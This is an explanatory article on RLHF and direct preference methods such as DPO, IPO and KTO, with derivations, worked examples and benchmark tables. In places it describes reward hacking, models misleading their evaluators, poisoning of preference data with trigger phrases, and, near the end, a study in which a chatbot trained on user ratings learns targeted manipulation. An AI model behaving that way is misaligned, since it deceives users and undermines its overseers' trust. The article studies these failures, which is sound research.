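# Whether direct preference optimization and similar methods escape the limitations of RLHF

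## RLHF, its known limitations, and what the newer methods remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document fluently, but it often ignores instructions or makes things up. RLHF corrects this indirectly. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly.

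Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford published in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also omit the reward model but use different formulas. All three need only a fixed set of judged responses. Several of RLHF's many documented weaknesses seem to lie in the reward model, which raises the question of whether the newer methods escape them.

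The standard form of RLHF dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and co-authors applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Its best-known early use on a general-purpose language model was at OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for alignment after pretraining.

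### The three steps

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Before RLHF begins, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers written by people. They keep a frozen copy of the result, the reference model π_ref, to compare the policy against during later training.

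The first step is to collect human judgments. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks a chatbot how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a short explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. A judge picks the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one preference pair, and a training set contains many thousands of these pairs. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons, so a different contractor would have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels.

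The second step fits the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The labelers supply choices and no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the polite answer scores two points above the curt one, the formula gives it an 88 percent chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50 percent. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to models of discrete choice, which researchers first used to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between means of urban transport. The formula follows if a judge perceives each response's true reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever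 response looks better.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

which is about 0.13 when the polite answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding the same constant to every response to a prompt therefore changes nothing, a fact on which the derivation of DPO depends. The fit is never perfect. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of labelers they had trained on and 69.6 percent of the choices of the group left out.

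The third step trains the policy against the reward model. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

E is the average over prompts x from a prompt collection and responses y that the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how strong the penalty is. With β at 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward.

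Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers cannot train the policy by differentiating the score with respect to its parameters. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead. PPO samples responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. It then compares the scores with the estimates of another network, the value function, which predicts how well the policy will do from a given point in the text. PPO makes tokens that led to better results than predicted more probable and the others less probable, with a cap that keeps each update small. A typical run involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

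The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only a sample of possible text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, says that in ordinary RLHF the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring one. Early experiments without the penalty often produced models that wrote high-scoring nonsense.

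### The 2023 catalogue of limitations

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard list of RLHF's problems, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still relies on it. The 2023 paper sorts 23 problems by the part of the process in which each arises. It classifies each as either tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reasonably address it, or fundamental, meaning that no form of RLHF could fully overcome it.

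| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative evaluators; evaluators with harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; evaluators who see only part of the situation; bias in the choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; evaluators whom a model can mislead; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback |
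| Reward model | The difficulty and expense of checking a reward model | The poor fit between one person's values and any reward function; the use of one reward function for a diverse society; wrong generalization from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Difficult optimization; vulnerability to adversarial inputs; biases from pretraining; mode collapse | Failure in deployment despite correct rewards in training; power-seeking |
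| Joint training of reward model and policy | Shifts in the data as each network changes the other; the balance between efficiency and overfitting | None |

Some of these limitations, such as power-seeking and adversarial inputs, would affect almost any training method and have little to do with whether a reward model exists. Fewer of the entries are relevant to DPO.

Problems with feedback include evaluators' errors and biases, the risk that someone poisons the data, and the risk that a model misleads the people who judge it. A malicious labeler could poison the data by preferring the harmful response whenever a trigger phrase appears, which would train the model to misbehave in response to that phrase. A model can mislead evaluators even when no one is malicious, because labelers reward answers they approve of and may approve of a confident wrong answer.

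Comparisons also carry limited information, even when the judges are honest and careful. Casper and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two types of response. An evaluator always values type A at 1. The same evaluator values type B at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40 percent of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons.

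When evaluators disagree, a single reward function treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority view prevails. Reinforcement learning can also cause mode collapse, a narrowing of the model's range of responses. Casper and colleagues attribute this in part to an objective that favors giving the top-scoring answer every time.

The remaining entries involve the reward model or the process of optimizing against it. Many reward functions can fit the same judgments, even with unlimited data, and the one that training finds may go wrong on new text. Optimizing hard against such an imperfect measure leads to reward hacking, also called over-optimization, in which the score rises while the true quality falls. Reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its settings. The reward model and the policy also affect each other. If developers fit the reward model once and freeze it, the policy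 moves toward text on which the reward model is unreliable. If they keep collecting judgments on the policy's new responses, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features that it underrates disappear.

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as a combination of feedback, reward modeling and policy optimization, which excludes methods that train without a reward model. A problem they call "fundamental" to RLHF may therefore not arise in other methods, including DPO, so their reasons for each label are more useful here than the labels. They call the difficulty of judging superhuman work fundamental because human intelligence is limited, a reason that applies to any method that relies on human judgments. They acknowledge that the problem of representing a diverse society belongs to AI alignment in general. But they call reward hacking fundamental because an imperfect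 reward model always leaves hacking possible under reinforcement learning, and DPO has neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning step.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" cites DPO, which had appeared two months earlier, as one of several supervised alternatives to reinforcement learning that could address problems with the policy. It describes these alternatives as methods that use feedback from a reward model, which fits DPO poorly. It does not examine which of its listed limitations DPO would remove.

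### Two claims about removing the reward model

DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so a single loss function replaces the second and third steps of RLHF. This removes the separate reward model, PPO, the value function and the sampling of new responses during training. DPO still relies on human judgments, and its loss still uses the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reference model and β.

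The weak claim for DPO is that this makes training simpler and steadier. Rafailov and colleagues made it in 2023, describing the method as stable and computationally light, with little need to tune its settings. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train, and Zeng and colleagues point to the memory saved by not storing a reward network. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a bad one can spoil the policy. The weak claim is fairly safe as a statement about engineering, since less can go wrong with fewer networks and no sampling loop. But it addresses mainly one of the 23 entries in the catalogue, the difficulty of optimizing the policy.

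The strong claim is that these methods are safer as well as more convenient, because without a reward model the policy has nothing to exploit and reward hacking cannot occur. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*, the paper that introduced DPO, does not go that far, and lists how over-optimization shows up in DPO as a question for future work.

Evidence for the strong claim comes from ordinary RLHF. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the responses that a policy generated during PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. Using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, they measured how often the smaller reward model used in training agreed with it on which response was better. Agreement was 75.9 percent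 for responses made up of token choices that the smaller model's training data supported. It was 58.1 percent, not far above chance, for responses that strayed outside that data, and the share of such responses grew as training went on. Two repeat runs showed gaps of about 9 and 16 points. A simulated judge is a weaker standard than people, but the pattern is what one would expect if the policy starts producing text that the reward model cannot assess. DPO does not use a separate model to score its policy's new responses during training, so this particular failure cannot occur.

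Whether that eliminates reward hacking depends on what causes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports two prevailing explanations for reward hacking in RLHF. One is the failure on unfamiliar text that Dai and colleagues measured. The other is that a reward model learns to give high scores to features that merely accompany good responses. If labelers tended to choose longer answers, for example, a model fitted to their choices may reward length for its own sake. The strong claim addresses the first explanation much better than the second, because these accidental regularities are already present in the labelers' judgments, and DPO fits the same judgments.

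The two claims can therefore be judged one limitation at a time, by checking whether each limitation arose in a part of RLHF that the new method removed. Poisoned labels remain a problem because DPO trains on the labels directly, while the instability of PPO goes away because DPO does not use PPO. Reward hacking is contested because its two explanations place it in different parts of the process. This test can predict which old problems will disappear, but not which new ones will appear, and removing a part that caused problems may create others if that part was also useful. For example, the reward model in RLHF scores responses that no person has judged, though sometimes badly. DPO does not score those responses during training, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on the pairs that people did judge.

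## How DPO, IPO and KTO learn without a separate reward model

In RLHF, PPO searches for the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO uses a known solution to this problem, a formula that gives the best policy for a given reward function. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward function for which a given policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues used this rearranged form to fit the policy directly to the judges' choices. Nathan Lambert sets out the algebra in four steps in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF.

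### The derivation of DPO

The first step solves the RLHF objective for a given reward. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then leaves the average of

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ] )

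The square brackets hold the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If these products added up to 1 over all possible responses, they would form a probability distribution, and the expression would be the KL divergence of the policy from it. They do not add up to 1, so the derivation divides them by their total, Z(x), which mathematicians call the partition function. Z(x) depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, so dividing by it does not change which policy is best. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the reweighted reference model itself:

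π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens each.

The second step inverts the formula. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

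The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the probability is lower. The second term still contains the sum that is impractical to compute.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

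P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

In the fourth step, the policy in training takes the place of the unknown π*, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

DPO's loss is the one RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score r. Computing it requires four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand. Doing so halves peak memory use, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF.

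Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this rewriting does not limit which rewards DPO can learn. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Every such family of rewards includes one of the form β log( π / π_ref ), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. Lambert remarks that people often think DPO trains a policy instead of learning a reward, when it does both with one set of parameters.

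The gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the model, has a simple reading. For each pair, a step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to β and to a weight,

σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight is 0.88 if the policy ranks it wrongly by two points of implicit reward, and 0.12 if the policy ranks it correctly by the same margin. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are still ranked wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight, the language model could degenerate. The weight depends only on the difference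 between the two implicit rewards, so the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable.

### A worked example, and the conditions behind it

In the example of the student answering a professor's email, suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce the polite reply or the curt one, 75 percent of judges prefer the polite one, and β is 0.5.

RLHF first fits the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the polite reply has a 75 percent chance of being preferred when its reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the curt reply's. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(r/β). If the two replies start out equally probable and β is 0.5, the polite reply becomes e^(2 ln 3) = 9 times as probable as the curt one, giving them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent.

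DPO skips the step of fitting separate rewards. Its loss, averaged over the judges, is smallest when σ of the difference in implicit rewards equals 0.75, so the difference must again be ln 3. That difference is 0.5 times the log of the ratio between the two replies' probabilities, so the ratio is 9 and DPO also ends at 90 to 10. The implicit rewards are about 0.29 for the polite reply and −0.80 for the curt one.

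In the example, a lower β makes the policy favor the polite reply more strongly. By either route, the policy reproduces the judges' 75 to 25 split at β = 1 and favors the polite reply by 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1.

Whether the two routes agree depends on three conditions. The first is full coverage, meaning that the judged data must include every response the reference model could give. If a third reply, a joke, is as likely as the other two under the reference model but nobody judged it, DPO's loss fixes the ratio of polite to curt at 9 to 1 and places no constraint on the joke. A policy that gives the polite, curt and joke replies probabilities of 90, 10 and 0 percent has the same loss as one that gives them 9, 1 and 90 percent. In RLHF, the reward model would score the joke, rightly or wrongly, and the penalty would apply to it too, so there would be a single best policy. *A General Theoretical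 Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced IPO, gives a similar three-response example in which infinitely many policies minimize IPO's loss.

The policy must also be able to represent the optimum. The derivation assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted freely, but a real network has a limited number of parameters, which all its responses share.

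Finally, both methods have to reach the optimum exactly. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that this can fail in practice. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method earned at each distance from the reference model. DPO earned more than PPO at every distance, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. In that comparison PPO had no reward-model error and pursued the same objective as DPO, so its shortfall must have come from the optimization. One weakness of DPO is that its KL constraint holds only at the optimum, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the score of each response it samples, so the constraint is active throughout training.

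Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share the same best policy even when the judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, because both methods fit that model to the same data and so make the same error. Their proof requires that some set of finite rewards fits the judgments best.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75 percent preference for one response corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, and a 99 percent preference to a gap of 4.60. When everyone who judged a pair chose the same response, no finite gap fits best, because the sigmoid function σ approaches 1 but never reaches it. The best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. The penalty that β controls, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, therefore has no effect.

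Labels are often unanimous when only a few people judge each pair of responses. If 80 percent of people would prefer one response, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it about half the time. If only one person judges each pair, every pair is unanimous, even if the public is almost evenly split.

In principle RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model is trained toward the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because reward models do not fit their data that closely. Developers regularize them, which keeps the rewards finite, so the penalty in the next step can keep the model close to its starting point. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward as an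 important source of regularization that DPO removes.

IPO replaces RLHF's reward, which can grow without limit, with the probability that a response would beat one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. The penalty for drift stays the same, so *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the reward can no longer overwhelm the penalty when labelers unanimously prefer one response.

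Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat both choices as members of one family, in which training maximizes some increasing function of a response's probability p of winning. If the function is the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is RLHF and DPO. If the function leaves p unchanged, the result is IPO, which is why its name includes the word "identity". Log-odds give great weight to changes near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99 to 99.9 percent counts for more than five times as much as raising it from 50 to 60 percent.

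IPO avoids a separate reward model in the same way as DPO, by inverting the formula for the best policy. Let h stand for how much more strongly the policy favors the chosen response than the reference model does:

h = log( π(chosen|x) / π(rejected|x) ) − log( π_ref(chosen|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) )

In this notation DPO's loss is −log σ(βh). At the IPO optimum, h equals the difference between the two responses' probabilities of winning, divided by β. Nobody knows those probabilities, but the labels are noisy samples of them. IPO counts each pair in both orders, with a target of 1/β in one order and 0 in the other. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant, the loss

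( h − 1/(2β) )²

When β is 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5, which means the policy should favor the chosen response over the rejected one 148 times as strongly as the reference model does. If h rises above 5, the loss grows and the next gradient step lowers h. DPO's gradient always pushes h higher, but with less weight as h grows. At the same β, a pair's weight is 0.38 when h is 5 and 0.007 when h is 50.

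The table applies both formulas to the polite and curt replies. Each cell gives the probability of the polite reply under the best policy, when the reference model gives that reply a probability of 50 percent.

| Judges who prefer the polite reply | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 71% | 73% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 52% |

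Going from 99 to 100 percent agreement cancels the effect of a tenfold increase in β under DPO but hardly matters under IPO. The table also shows that β has a different scale in the two methods. IPO's reward ranges only from 0 to 1, so a given β keeps the policy much closer to the reference model than it would under DPO.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the argument on toy problems. One had three possible responses and three recorded comparisons, which ranked the responses in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all its probability on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. Each policy had only three adjustable numbers, so the experiment confirms the algebra but reveals little about language models. In a large network, DPO's shrinking gradient limits how far the gap grows. So does ending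 training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept can help. A real run may therefore stop well short of the result the argument predicts for continued training.

A model can meet IPO's finite target and still rank the rejected response above the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is a fixed distance from wherever the reference model starts. If the reference model gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one, a model that meets the target at β = 0.1 still gives it almost seven times the probability. Correcting the order would require a smaller β, which would also loosen the constraint on every other pair.

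IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and researchers who want to allow for other patterns of preference often start from IPO. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) is one example. IPO still learns only which response won each comparison, so in the example from Casper and colleagues it would make the same mistake as RLHF, favoring the response that wins more often but is worth less on average.

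### KTO and responses marked good or bad

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt. Most feedback a deployed system receives is simpler, such as a thumbs-up on a single answer, and KTO works with this kind of label.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether such a weak signal could be enough by training models with a version of PPO that sampled no new responses and used no learned reward. Every chosen response counted as +1 and every rejected one as −1. This method matched DPO on every model tested except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

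They based a more principled method on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Each further dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

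KTO applies this to the log-ratio s = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. With z₀ as the reference point, the value of a response is

λ_D · σ( β(s − z₀) ) if the judge marked it good

λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − s) ) if the judge marked it bad

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, averaged over the data. Training raises good responses above the reference point and pushes bad ones below it. The logistic function replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original curve, which is numerically unstable in training, and the two λ weights replace their factor of 2.25.

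The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy has moved on its responses in general. Without it, a model could lower the loss just by favoring some style that appears in all the good responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises s for a good response from 0 to 10. If z₀ stays at 0, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the change is so indiscriminate that z₀ also rises to 10, the loss stays at 0.50.

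Computing z₀ properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but when they removed the reference point, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5 to 49.5 percent.

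KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. DPO gives nearly full weight to a pair that its implicit reward ranks badly wrong. In KTO, the logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an example far from the reference point has almost no influence. This helps when the example is mislabeled, but it also means the model may never learn a correctly labeled example that is hard to fit.

KTO's link to prospect theory is looser than its name suggests. Both λ weights are 1 by default, which removes the extra sensitivity to losses. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. They also say a curve fitted to monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

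In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both methods used the same data, with each preference pair split into one good and one bad example for KTO. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 percent after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then tested unbalanced data by discarding 90 percent of the good examples. This left one good example for every ten bad ones, and most of the bad examples no longer belonged to a pair. To compensate, they raised λ_D to 13.33 and left λ_U at 1. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed the one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

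A further test kept only one response per prompt, which cut KTO's training data by 72 percent. The KTO model won 63.1 percent of comparisons against the reference answers, and the DPO model, trained on all the pairs, won 60.0 percent. Both figures have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the test shows that KTO can learn without pairs but not that it outperforms DPO. All these labels came from preference datasets, where a "bad" response only lost to another and may still be good, so the label doesn't mean the same thing as a user's thumbs-down.

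Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially when the numbers of good and bad examples differ, and DPO when the data are preference pairs with little noise or contradiction. Later researchers have used KTO this way. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual and describes it as robust to label imbalance.

### SimPO and ORPO

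Two further methods also drop the reference model. In simple preference optimization (SimPO), the reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, chose this reward because it is close to what determines which text a model generates. DPO's implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so it can rank the chosen response first while the policy still finds the rejected one more likely. In their DPO runs, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with the higher average log-probability. SimPO also requires the chosen response to lead by a margin, γ:

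−log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected|x) − γ )

The vertical bars stand for a response's length in tokens. Nothing in this loss penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to prevent drift, and report that the model stayed close in their runs.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines preference training and the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes before it into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and found that the rejected responses also became more probable, since the ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term that discourages them. ORPO adds such a term to the usual loss on the chosen response. The term is a small multiple of −log σ of the log odds ratio between the two responses, where the odds are p/(1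 − p) and p is the typical probability per token.

Meng and colleagues compared all five methods on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version had only been fine-tuned on public example conversations, while the instruct version was an off-the-shelf assistant. The first two columns of results give win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, after correcting for judges' preference for longer answers. The last two give win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

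| Method | AlpacaEval 2, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, base | Arena-Hard, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 7.0% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 21.0% |

IPO scores below DPO in every column, even though it handles unanimous labels better. This suggests that DPO's infinite target was not the main limit on these models. It doesn't refute the argument for IPO, because the tests measure how highly a GPT-4 judge rates the answers, not how well β controls the policy. KTO scores below DPO in three of the four columns, which conflicts with its developers' own results. SimPO's lead was reported by the group that invented it, and all the methods were sensitive to their settings.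 Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### What has gone and what remains

| Part of RLHF | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' labels | Kept, as pairs | Kept, as pairs | Kept, as single responses marked good or bad |
| Separate reward network | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Reward | β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model | The same log-ratio, with a fixed target for the gap between two responses | The same log-ratio, measured from a reference point |
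| Model of how judges choose | Bradley-Terry | Probability of winning | Value function adapted from prospect theory |
| Sampling from the policy during training | Gone | Gone | Gone, with a batch estimate in its place |
| PPO and its value function | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Reference model and β | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The derivation explains why dropping PPO also removes the instability of reinforcement learning. PPO learns from individual scores, which mean little without a baseline for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term β log Z(x) serves as this baseline. It does not affect which policy is best, but without it the training signal can be very noisy, so RLHF has to estimate it with a value function or use some other baseline. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels.

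These methods remove sampling only from the training loop. Some model still had to write the responses that people judged, ideally the reference model. When the preference pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

The preference labels can also come from a separate reward model. For the instruct models in their comparison, Meng and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model, PairRM. They labeled the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DPO, IPO and KTO needed no reward model during training, but they learned from PairRM's labels, including any errors in them.

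## Errors, biases and manipulation in the judgments

RLHF and the offline methods learn from the same kind of labels. In RLHF, a wrong label distorts the reward model, which then misdirects the policy, while in DPO, IPO and KTO the label misdirects the policy directly. The loss determines how strongly the policy follows the labels but contains no information about which labels are wrong.

### When judges overlook the better response

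In a hypothetical example from Casper and colleagues, type B responses are worth 4 on average and type A responses are worth 1. The evaluator overlooks B's merit 60 percent of the time and then values it at zero, so A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Suppose that the reference model gives the two types equal probability and that β is 0.1.

RLHF's reward model fits the 60 percent preference for A with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 4.05, so the best policy makes A e^4.05, or about 58, times as probable as B. DPO gives the same ratio. IPO uses the winning probabilities directly, and its log-ratio is (0.6 − 0.4)/(2 × 0.1) = 1, which makes A about 2.7 times as probable as B.

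| Policy | Probability of A | Average value of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 50% | 2.5 |
| RLHF or DPO | 98% | 1.05 |
| IPO | 73% | 1.8 |
| RLHF with the true average values as rewards | almost 0% | 4.0 |

All three methods leave the policy worse than it was before training. IPO does less damage only because it changes the policy less at this β. RLHF with a β of about 0.4 would also give A a probability of 73 percent. KTO also favors A if judges mark a response as good whenever they see value in it, because A then gets a good mark every time and B only 40 percent of the time.

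Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 60 percent more precisely. Casper and colleagues note that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance, and B's median value here is zero. Numerical ratings would reveal B's advantage, averaging 1 for A and 4 for B. But people find it hard to put numbers on quality, use scales differently, and give ratings that depend on the order in which they see the examples.

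Random mistakes are less serious. Suppose 90 percent of judges prefer the better response, and a fifth of all labels are then reversed by accident. The better response still wins 74 percent of the recorded comparisons, so training still favors it, but more weakly. A loss function can compensate for the reversed labels if their share is known. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests with corrupted preference data, covers a variant of DPO designed for a small share of reversed labels. In the A and B example, however, the judges usually err in the same direction, and the data look exactly like data from judges who really prefer A.

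Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### Users who reward manipulation

A policy can also learn to mislead its judges into approving responses that don't deserve approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by using KTO to train a chatbot on simulated users' ratings.

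The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and tested it in four settings, where users talked about a personal struggle, asked for help with a booking, sought advice on a risky decision, or raised political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

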